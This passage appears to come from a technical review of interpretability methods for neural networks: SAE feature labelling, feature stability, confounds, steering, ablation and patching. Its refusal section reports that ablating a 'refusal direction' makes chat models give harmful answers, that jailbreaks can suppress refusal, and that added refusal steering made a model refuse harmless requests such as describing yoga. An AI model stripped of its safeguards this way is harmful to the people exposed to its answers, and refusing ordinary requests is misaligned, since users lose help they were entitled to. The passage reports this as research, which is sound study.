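Searching a large dictionary for one concept creates the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. Suppose a researcher has an SAE with 65,000 features and 16 texts, 8 deceptive and 8 honest. For each feature, she ranks the texts by how strongly the feature activates on them, and she looks for a feature that ranks every deceptive text above every honest one.

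Now suppose that no feature has anything to do with deception, or with any other difference between the two groups. If there are no ties, every ordering of the texts is equally likely for each feature. There are 12,870 ways to choose which 8 of the 16 texts take the top places, and only one of them puts the deceptive texts there. So:

expected number of perfect features = 65,000 ÷ 12,870 ≈ 5

If the features are independent, the researcher has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one with 100% accuracy, and she will probably find several. If she also accepts features that respond less to deception, she should expect about ten.

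The average of five assumes that there are no ties, though it does not assume independence. Many SAE features are exactly zero on most texts, and such a feature can separate the groups perfectly only if it fires on all eight deceptive texts. A feature that fires on a random tenth of texts would separate the groups perfectly less than once in 100 million tries. The calculation therefore suits neurons, which are rarely exactly zero, and features that fire somewhere in almost every long text. Perfect separation by chance is less likely for sparser features and short texts.

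The usual remedy is held-out data, meaning texts that played no part in the search. The researcher picks her five features and sets their thresholds using the first 16 texts, then tests them on 8 new deceptive and 8 new honest ones. If all five features did well on the first texts only by luck, the chance that any of them separates the new texts perfectly is at most about 1 in 2,600. She can use the new texts this way only once, because if all five features fail and she picks five more, the new texts have become part of the search.

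She could also demand stronger evidence at the start. To keep the chance of any lucky success below 5%, she must require a result that each feature has less than a 0.05 ÷ 65,000 chance of achieving by luck, or one in 1.3 million. No result on 16 texts is that unlikely, but the chance of perfectly separating 12 deceptive texts from 12 honest ones is about one in 2.7 million. Neither remedy helps if the deceptive texts also differ from the honest ones in some other way, such as length, and the new texts differ in the same way.

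Korznikov and colleagues think this kind of luck helps explain why their partly random SAEs did well at predicting concepts from single features. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

### What a label refers to after retraining

A feature can beat all these baselines and still be missing when someone trains the SAE again. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and paired each feature in one SAE with its best match in another. They counted a feature as shared if the pair had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Two SAEs for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the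 features in any one appeared in none of the others.

Some of these unshared features have good labels. One is labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and the label has a detection score of 0.87. The nearest feature in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10, and its label was about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model actually uses.

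Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They found an average similarity of about 0.80 across all matched pairs for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. This could be compatible with Paulo and Belrose's result, since an average of 0.80 could come from three quarters of the pairs at 0.95 and the rest at 0.35. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary and chose the settings that gave the most consistent features. However, Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than the older design with a penalty on activations, while Song and colleagues found it more stable.

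Song and colleagues found that rare features were the least stable, with an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest and 0.96 for the most common. This matters for safety because the concepts people most want to detect may be rare in ordinary text. Less similar features also had less similar labels. A language model rated how similar two labels were in meaning, from 1 to 10, and the average rating was 8.3 for the most similar pairs of features and 1.7 for the least similar.

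Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues ran the largest of these tests in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly all runs or in almost none. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. The unstable features' labels were also more often about spelling and punctuation, and GPT-5 could tell the two kinds of feature apart with 88% accuracy from the labels alone.

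Unstable features were not just noise, because although the individual directions changed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of activation space. Similarly, one can describe positions in a room equally well with axes along the walls or with axes turned at an angle, but a label attached to an axis in one set may have no counterpart in the other.

An unstable feature can therefore have a correct label, provided that the label refers to a numbered feature of a named SAE. The Supreme Court label, for example, may describe its feature well. A researcher claiming that Pythia itself has a unit for such citations needs more evidence, starting with the share of other training runs in which the feature reappears.

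## Telling a concept apart from what usually accompanies it

A feature can beat every baseline, reappear in every training run and still have the wrong label. Suppose a feature fires on written reasoning because people who reason on paper often write "wait" and "therefore". The label "reasoning" will fit most of the texts that activate it, but the feature lacks discriminant validity, because it responds to the words and not to the reasoning. To find this out, a researcher has to separate the two, which takes four groups of texts:

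| | With "wait" or "therefore" | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A worked solution in its usual style | The same solution, reworded |
| No reasoning | A recipe with the words inserted | An ordinary recipe |

Natural collections contain few texts with only the reasoning or only the words that usually accompany it. If 480 of 1,000 texts have both, 480 have neither, 20 have only the reasoning, and 20 have only the words, a detector that responds only to the words will classify 96% of them correctly. With 250 texts in each group, it will classify 50% correctly, the same as guessing.

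Let f be the share of texts in a group on which the feature fires. Then:

effect of the concept = ½ × [f(reasoning, words) − f(no reasoning, words)] + ½ × [f(reasoning, no words) − f(no reasoning, no words)]

effect of the companion = ½ × [f(reasoning, words) − f(reasoning, no words)] + ½ × [f(no reasoning, words) − f(no reasoning, no words)]

The first formula varies the concept while holding its companion fixed, and the second does the reverse. A word detector scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, while an ideal reasoning feature scores 1 and 0. A feature that fires only when both are present scores ½ on each. The companion can be a word, the source of the texts, their language, or a shape in a picture.

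### One BERT neuron in three collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for meaning in single neurons of BERT's last layer. They used 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and online novels. For each neuron they examined, they read the ten sentences from one collection that activated it most.

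On Quora, neuron 221 looked like a detector of questions about songs. Its top sentences asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The pattern did not hold when the same neuron was run on other collections. On one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences described events and began with dates, such as "On 16 June 2006". On the novels, they described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

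Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were the ones that activated a neuron most strongly or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the random sets. But like Neuron 221, the neurons they examined tended to have different patterns in different collections, with an average of 2.5 across the four. Random directions in activation space produced patterns too, in 82% of cases, so the patterns are not evidence that neurons are special.

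Part of the explanation is that sentences from the four collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and neighbouring sentences within a region tend to be alike. The sentences furthest in any direction therefore often resemble one another. Similarly, most people in Italy's northernmost towns speak German, and Spain's northernmost towns are on the coast, but "north" doesn't mean "German-speaking" or "coastal". Bolukbasi and colleagues also blame the annotators' imagination, since one annotator found 1.6 patterns per direction and another only 0.56.

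The song label was based only on top examples from Quora, and we can't tell from these whether the pattern reflects what the neuron responds to or what Quora questions are like. The label might still be useful for Quora, but not for BERT in general. Some directions had a more general meaning. In 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs the researchers checked, the word became steadily more or less frequent as activation rose in all four collections. By chance, this would happen in 1.7% of pairs in a single collection, and far more rarely in all four.

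Drawing text from several sources makes it less likely that a concept will be confused with what usually accompanies it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, a large collection assembled from many smaller ones, and every set of top prompts came from at least two of them. According to the paper, the confusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations only in one kind of text.

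### "Reasoning" features that respond to phrases

Several research groups have looked for reasoning features by comparing a model's activations on step-by-step solutions with its activations on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested what this comparison finds. They first wrote down what a genuine reasoning feature must do:

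- It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
- It does not fire on other text merely because that text contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in another style without changing its logic.

These conditions cover both halves of the test design. The second adds the companion without the concept, and the third keeps the concept while changing the companion.

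To select candidates, they measured each feature's highest activation in passages of 64 tokens and calculated:

d = (average on reasoning text − average on ordinary web text) ÷ standard deviation within the two groups

By convention, a d of 0.8 is large. If activations followed a bell curve, a random reasoning passage would then have a higher activation than a random web passage about 71% of the time. Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the highest d in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and set of reasoning text. For their three main models, the average d of these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so the usual evidence for calling them reasoning features was good.

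They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into the web text, which contained no reasoning. They inserted either three single tokens, short phrases, or tokens with the words that usually come before them. Depending on the configuration, 45% to 90% of the candidates became more active. This range includes weak effects, with d as low as 0.2, and counts each feature by whichever kind of insertion worked best. In the main models, 23% to 66% of the candidates showed large effects, with an average of 44%.

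The remaining features needed a different test because no short phrase activated them. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each feature detected and write two kinds of counterexample. A false alarm was a text without reasoning that raised the feature above half its highest activation on the reasoning texts. A miss was a paraphrase of real reasoning that left it below 5% of that value. The model had up to ten rounds and could stop early once it had three of each. It classified none of the 248 features tested as genuine. Many fired on openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", regardless of what followed.

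The zero is less informative than it looks, because a persistent search may find three exceptions to almost any label. To interpret it, we would need to know how often a feature with a good label passes the same search. The insertion test is easier to interpret because it makes the same change to many texts and measures the average effect.

An SAE's training may favour such phrases. Ma and colleagues describe the activation on a reasoning text as:

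h = a v + b g

Here v is the direction of a cue such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The rest of the reasoning, b g, is spread over many other directions, because people can express the same reasoning in many ways. If all these directions are at right angles and the dictionary contains them, minimising the SAE's loss reduces the amount in each direction by λ/2 and sets anything smaller to zero. (λ is the weight of the penalty on activity.)

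Suppose a and b are both 1, there are 100 other directions, and λ is 0.6. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The other directions typically have a size of 0.1 each, below the cut-off of 0.3, so almost all of them are set to zero. The cue keeps 49% of its squared length and the rest of the reasoning keeps less than 0.3%, although both started out about equally large. This is an idealised case, since a real SAE learns its directions during training, but it gives a reason to expect the problem.

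The candidates came from comparing reasoning text with web pages, and one of the two sets of reasoning text consists of solutions to hard mathematics problems. These solutions differ from web pages in subject, vocabulary and tone as well as in reasoning, so a high d could reflect any of these differences. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this comparison. The models may still represent reasoning across many features, or in features that respond partly to reasoning and partly to phrases.

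Their steering results are also less clear than their summary suggests. They report minimal changes in test scores after turning up three candidates. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, turning up one feature reduced accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%, and turning up another reduced it to 20.2%. These features may matter for answering the questions, or a strong push in almost any direction may disrupt the model, and turning the features up cannot distinguish between these explanations.

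### The same meaning in other words and letters

Changing the wording can alter an SAE's output considerably even when the meaning stays the same. Karne, who showed that features for political leaders and Olympic athletes missed many Serbian sentences, also measured this effect for whole sets of features. Serbian uses both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert between them without loss, so a researcher can change the script while keeping the language, words and meaning the same.

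Karne used 300 sentences from news, children's educational texts and travel guides, and compared the features active at the last token of each version:

overlap = features active on both versions ÷ features active on at least one

| What differs between the two sentences | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Script (Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters) | 0.73 |
| Wording (two English versions) | 0.63 |
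| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English and reworded Russian) | 0.39 |
| Script, language, wording and meaning | 0.13 |

The difference between 0.39 and 0.13 is good evidence that some features respond to meaning. But an overlap of 0.63 means that two English versions share only about 77% of their active features, if both activate equally many. These SAEs have roughly 10 to 20 features active at a time, so rewording a sentence typically replaces three or four of them. An explanation of a model's answer that lists the active features would therefore change somewhat when the prompt is reworded, even if its meaning stays the same.

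The script comparison also tests individual labels. The features Karne tested had all fired in both English and Russian, and their labels described content, such as "diseases and conditions", so the choice of alphabet should make no difference. It made almost none in layer 16, where the features missed 21.3% of the Cyrillic sentences and 20.8% of the Latin ones. By layer 53, the ratio of the Cyrillic miss rate to the Latin one had risen from 1.02 to 1.35. Over the same layers, the miss rate for reworded English fell from 14.8% to 7.3%.

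The gap between English and Serbian is partly due to how Karne selected features. Every feature had already fired on the original English sentence, which gave English an advantage, so Karne treats the cross-language miss rates as upper bounds. The comparison between the two scripts does not have this problem, because Karne used neither script to select features.

The most likely cause is how often the model saw each form in training. English accounts for 40% to 45% of pages in a large public crawl of the web, Russian for 6% to 7%, and Serbian for less than 0.3%. Most Serbian web text is in Latin letters. The miss rates follow the same order. But three languages are too few to establish the cause, and two of them, Serbian and Russian, are closely related.

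In a manual check of features with misses, most labels fitted the examples that activated the features most strongly. Those examples could support a claim only about the kinds of text they came from, but the labels were not limited to those kinds of text. Karne suggests showing labelling models examples in several languages, or having pipelines flag features that respond differently to equivalent texts.

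### Exceptions that a reader could not guess

A feature can also miss part of its concept even when the language and style stay the same. One cause is absorption, as when an "algebra" feature fires in place of a "maths" feature. The SAE's loss can cause this.

Suppose the model represents any mathematical text with a direction m, and adds a second direction, a, when the text is about algebra. Both have length one and are at right angles. The activation on an algebra text is then m + a, and an SAE can reconstruct it exactly in two ways:

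| Dictionary | Active features on algebra | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "Maths" = m, "algebra" = a | "Maths" at 1, "algebra" at 1 | 2λ |
| "Maths" = m, "algebra" = (m + a) ÷ √2 | "Algebra" at √2 | 1.41λ |

The second dictionary has the lower penalty, so training favours it. The encoder can keep the "maths" feature inactive on algebra texts by computing m·h − a·h, which is 1 on a geometry text and 0 on an algebra text. Training also favours absorption in an SAE that keeps only the k largest activations, because absorption frees one of the k places.

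A reader who sees the "maths" feature fire on geometry, calculus and statistics can't tell from these examples that it misses algebra. The label that the labelling model writes is also unlikely to mention this gap, and the usual scores barely change. If 5% of mathematical texts are about algebra, the feature can miss all of them and still fire on 95% of mathematical texts.

To test for absorption, the researcher compares the "maths" feature with a probe trained to detect mathematics directly from the activations. In this example the probe gives m·h = 1 for both algebra and geometry, so the model still represents algebra as mathematics. The researcher then checks which feature is active on the texts that "maths" misses. If that feature's direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the probe's, as (m + a) ÷ √2 does, absorption is a good explanation. If the probe also fails on algebra,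 the better explanation is that the model does not group algebra with the rest of mathematics.

Kim and colleagues' feature for words beginning with "sta", which doesn't fire on "state", may be a real example of absorption. Absorption requires one concept to be nested inside another, so Ma and colleagues distinguish it from their own result, in which the penalty can remove most of the reasoning even if the dictionary is perfect. Karne mentions the reverse possibility, that a more general feature fires on the Serbian sentences that a specific one misses. In that case, the model may have kept some of the meaning even though the labelled feature didn't fire.

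### Cats, cars and V shapes

A label can also list several things that usually accompany a concept and miss the one concept they share. The best-known possible example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition model. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, that the neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers took these responses as evidence that networks represent unrelated concepts in one neuron, and this belief is a main reason for using SAEs.

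Nick Cammarata, who helped make the example famous in 2020, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026 that he and others had misread the evidence. On the new reading, described by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, this neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and the jets of water from a fireboat excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

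The older reading relied on images that a program had generated to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training pictures included many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur tended to appear in the generated images whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team constrained the program so that its images activated the network more as real pictures do. They also looked at what suppresses the neuron, which the older work had neglected. 雷峰网 describes a similar correction to a group of neurons once thought to detect dogs. On the new account, they detect objects that face the camera and have two symmetrical sides.

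The four-group design could settle the matter for neuron 4e:55, with shape in one role and the type of object in the other:

| New test pictures | Prediction if it detects V shapes | Prediction if it detects cats and cars |
|---|---|---|
| V shapes without cats or cars, such as paper planes and plain drawings | Fires | Stays silent |
| Cat faces and car fronts edited to look round | Stays silent | Fires |

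If the neuron fires on both kinds of picture, each reading is partly right, and the sizes of the two effects indicate how much. Flames and fireboats are already evidence for the V-shape reading, since neither is an animal or a car. Foxes are weaker evidence because they look like cats. The second row matters more, because the V-shape reading could be wrong even if the neuron fires on every V. Researchers would also have to specify the angle, size and position of a V in advance, since almost any photograph contains two lines that meet at a point.

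Cammarata's larger claim is that most neurons are understandable. He treats each neuron as having two poles, the positive and negative sides of its activation. From early audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the numbers depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing.

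The weak point is deciding what counts as one thing. In his account, one neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history explains the combination, but a label for the finished neuron still has to cover both the letters and the phrase. A researcher who can link items freely could find a single theme in almost any list. In BERT, annotators found patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons. The V-shape reading is less vulnerable to this problem than most because it predicts which new pictures will fail to excite the neuron.

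雷峰网 reports that Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the model. Each of the ten neurons then covered a broader range of similar shapes. One, for example, covered both curves and rings. This is some evidence against the idea that networks mix unrelated concepts when they run short of neurons.

Critics have mostly replied to the essay as a whole rather than to its account of this neuron. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, collects three replies. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center writes that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds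 the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture much. All three could be right even if neuron 4e:55 does detect V shapes, because one corrected label is little evidence about the rest of a network.

In later work on language models, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay). inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, questions whether they are sparse. Larger models can make nearly the same predictions with a smaller share of their neurons, but they still need more neurons for each token, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. This makes a model's computation harder to follow, but it doesn't show that any single neuron mixes unrelated concepts.

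A neuron can seem to represent several concepts because the person interpreting it lacks the one concept it tracks. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of a unit that tracks entropy, a physical measure of disorder. Entropy rises when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so someone who has never heard of entropy concludes that the unit tracks two things.

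The shared concept may also be in the neuron's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of a Gospel (John). In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". Its machine-written label describes only when the neuron activates and doesn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once about 1% of the time or less.

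## Testing whether the labelled component affects behaviour

The machine-written label for the "John" neuron described when the neuron is active but left out its effect on the output. The reverse also happens, when a label fits a component's activations perfectly but the model never uses them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a model small enough to show this by hand. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers and combines them into an output y:

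h = (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first hidden number always equals x, so a probe could read the input from it perfectly. But its weight in the output is zero, so changing it doesn't change the output. The second is always 0, so it carries no information about x, but raising it would change the output.

In GPT-2 Small, each layer contains a block of 3,072 neurons whose combined output is only 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space, three quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on the block's output. Activations along these dimensions can still correlate with a concept, and a probe can detect that correlation.

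### Steering, ablation and patching

To find out whether a model uses a component, researchers change the component while the model runs. Let h be the model's activation, r a direction of length one, and r·h the strength of that direction in h. The three standard changes are:

steering: h′ = h + α r

ablation: h′ = h − (r·h) r

patching: h′ = h + (r·hₛ − r·h) r

Here α is the steering strength, and hₛ is the activation from a run on another input, the source. Patching is the interchange intervention that Huang and colleagues used on neurons, applied to a direction. To ablate an SAE feature with activation z and direction d, researchers subtract z d from h. Some researchers set z to its average instead of zero.

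Steering tests sufficiency, meaning whether raising the component is enough to produce the behaviour. Ablation tests necessity, or whether the behaviour stops without the component. Patching tests mediation, or whether the difference between two inputs reaches the output through the component. In the small model, with x = 1 and a normal output of 1, the tests give these outputs:

| Hidden number | Predicts x? | Steering: add 1 | Ablation: set to 0 | Patching from a run with x = 5 |
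|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Perfectly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | No | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | Perfectly | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Only h₃ passes all three. Steering h₂ changes the output more than steering h₃ does, although the model never uses h₂ in an ordinary run. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence about how the unedited model works.

A large change to the activations may affect the output merely because it is large, so an intervention also needs a baseline. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the weights of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B to find features that should promote a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". They ablated 100 of these features per layer, one at a time, and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. For each one, they also ablated a comparison feature of matching size that was active at the same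 position but had no coherent group of tokens. The chosen feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. This is good evidence for labels such as "promotes words about cold", but it does not test labels that describe what activates a feature.

### Faithful and complete circuits

To test a circuit, researchers usually keep the circuit and ablate the rest of the model. Let F(M) be the whole model's average score on a task, and F(C) its score when only the circuit C is intact. Two common requirements are:

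faithfulness: F(C) ≈ F(M)

completeness: F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K), for every group K of components in C

A faithful circuit can do the task alone. A complete circuit also includes the backup routes, so damaging it has the same effect as damaging the whole model in the same place. In Méloux and colleagues' two-unit example, the circuit containing only unit A is faithful because it scores 100%, as the whole model does. It is incomplete because, when A is removed, the circuit performs at chance while the whole model still scores 100% using unit B.

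A circuit with 20 components has more than a million possible groups K, so researchers can test only a sample of them. Even a faithful and complete circuit may have the wrong label. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) described a circuit in GPT-2 Small that supplies the missing name in sentences about two people. One such sentence begins with Mary and John going shopping and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The answer, Mary, is both the recipient of the milk and the only name that appears once. Researchers therefore cannot use faithfulness on such sentences to choose between the labels "finds the recipient" and "finds the name that appears once". They need sentences for which the two labels imply different answers.

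### The refusal direction

Refusal is the best-known behaviour for which both steering and ablation support a label. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, all of which newer models have since overtaken. For each model, they calculated:

r = average activation on 128 harmful instructions − average activation on 128 harmless instructions

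This gave one candidate direction for each layer and token position after the instruction. They used 64 other instructions to choose the candidate that controlled refusal best while changing little else, then tested it on new instructions.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token, the models refused less often and gave harmful answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B refused to describe the benefits of yoga, with the explanation that such information "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". A broken model that writes nonsense would also avoid those phrases, so they had another model judge whether the answers were harmful.

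They also tested whether removing the direction harmed the models' other abilities. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA comes close to topics that models refuse to discuss, because it includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes. The small changes on the other three tests make it unlikely that the models stopped refusing because of general damage to their abilities.

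The experiment supports "refusal direction" as a description of the direction's effect on behaviour, but it does not settle which concept the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could represent "harm" or "danger", which is plausible because they found it by comparing harmful with harmless requests.

Later work has distinguished between some of these possibilities. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and another for refusal in the tokens after it. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, so the original direction isn't the only one.

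In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked at reasons for refusing other than harm. They calculated directions for eleven sets of prompts, including incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as human. In Gemma 2 9B, these directions typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet steering along any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The main difference was in how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information.

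Ablation separated the directions better than steering, since all eleven directions passed the steering test. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in the sets unrelated to safety. The safety direction therefore appears necessary for refusing harmful requests, but not for refusal in general.

### A patch that opens a new route

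Patching can fail even when it changes the answer exactly as predicted. The misleading edit that Lamsiyah and colleagues described comes from Makelov and colleagues, who patched the small model along a direction that combines h₁ with h₂:

v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0)

With x = 1, the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1). Patching along v from a run with x = 5 changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes although h₃ is still 1, because the patch lets h₁ affect h₂, which doesn't normally happen in the model.

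The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 Small. In Kevin Wang and colleagues' circuit, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers use this to choose the other name. The block of neurons in layer 8 lies between them but had seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues searched this block for a direction that would switch the answer when patched. They measured success by the gap between the model's scores for the correct name and the repeated one:

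decrease = 1 − (gap after patching) ÷ (gap before patching)

A decrease of 0% means no change, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Decrease in the gap | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole block of neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that has no effect on the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
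| Learned direction in the model's main activations after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the corresponding part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction nearly halved the gap, but patching the whole block that contains it did not reduce the gap. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that does not affect the block's output. This is strong evidence that the patch created the route through which it had its effect. The direction in the main activations passed the same check, so patching a direction is not always misleading.

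In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and consider these effects facts about how models represent information. They also argue that the check is faulty because it rejects the small model's genuine direction, (0, 0, 1). Removing the ignored part of this direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

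That calculation uses a direction shorter than length one. Rescaling it to length one, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5. What remains of the misleading direction v points the same way, so it also gives 5. The genuine direction does no better than the misleading one in either calculation, so Wu and colleagues are right that the check cannot separate them in this model. This is because the model's output is a single number, so only one direction can affect it. The check is more likely to work in GPT-2, where the block's output has 768 numbers.

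Wu and colleagues also object that switching 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that three components with effects of this size would together be enough to change the answer. Whichever side is right, a researcher who patches a direction should also patch the whole component, because this takes little extra work and can reveal the problem.

### Why good detectors can be poor controls

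Researchers cannot infer the effect of changing a component from how well it detects a concept. Suppose two numbers in a model's activations are always equal, and the output copies the second. A probe on the first will predict the output perfectly, but raising only the first will not change the output.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use this example and prove a more general result. A second model that copied the first number would produce exactly the same data in ordinary runs, but raising the first number would change its output. In statistical terms, the data do not *identify* the effect, because different effects fit them equally well. Therefore, no correlation, probe or other score computed from any number of ordinary runs can establish whether a component affects the output without further assumptions.

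With access to the model, researchers can estimate the effect from its gradient, which is how fast the output changes with each number in the activation:

estimated effect = average over prompts of (planned change in the activation · gradient)

Guo and colleagues compared this gradient estimate with probes on four pairs of models and SAEs, using tasks such as recalling capitals and doing arithmetic. For features chosen by a standard discovery method, the estimated effect was typically 3% to 5% of what the probe implied. When they ablated single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases where ablation had an effect, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below 50% partly because it read only the last token, so it predicted no change for features inactive there, which they counted as wrong. The gradient describes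 small changes, and it became unreliable for most features under very strong steering.

Even when the model does use a concept, the best direction for detecting it may not be the best one for steering it. Suppose a model's activation contains two numbers:

a = truth + length

b = length

Here "truth" is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and "length" varies independently of truth. The best probe calculates a − b, which removes length and leaves truth. Its direction is (1, −1). Steering along it raises a but also lowers b, which shifts the model's record of the text's length. True and false statements differ on average only in a, so the direction (1, 0) is better for steering.

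Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three language models by comparing a range of directions:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, rescaled to length one

Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Σ describes how activations vary among texts of the same class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives more weight to removing irrelevant variation, as the probe a − b does. A very large λ gives the plain difference Δμ. To make the comparison fair, the steering strength for each direction was set to cause the same amount of change in the model's predictions on neutral text.

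For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe was not the best steering direction in any of the three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was at least as close to Δμ, the difference in means, as the best probe was. For sentiment, a direction between Δμ and the probe steered 27% to 56% more strongly than Δμ, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used the same kind of text.

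SAE features show a similar division. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which track patterns in the model's input, from output features, which change its output. One input feature in Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary". Strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying an output feature for hair instead produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. To find output features, they amplified each feature on a neutral prompt and measured how much more likely its associated words became. Features rarely scored highly in both roles, and output features were mostly in later layers.

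Choosing features by this output score made steering with SAEs two to three times better than in previously published results. The improvement over the study's own unfiltered features was smaller, from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another, on a scale from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

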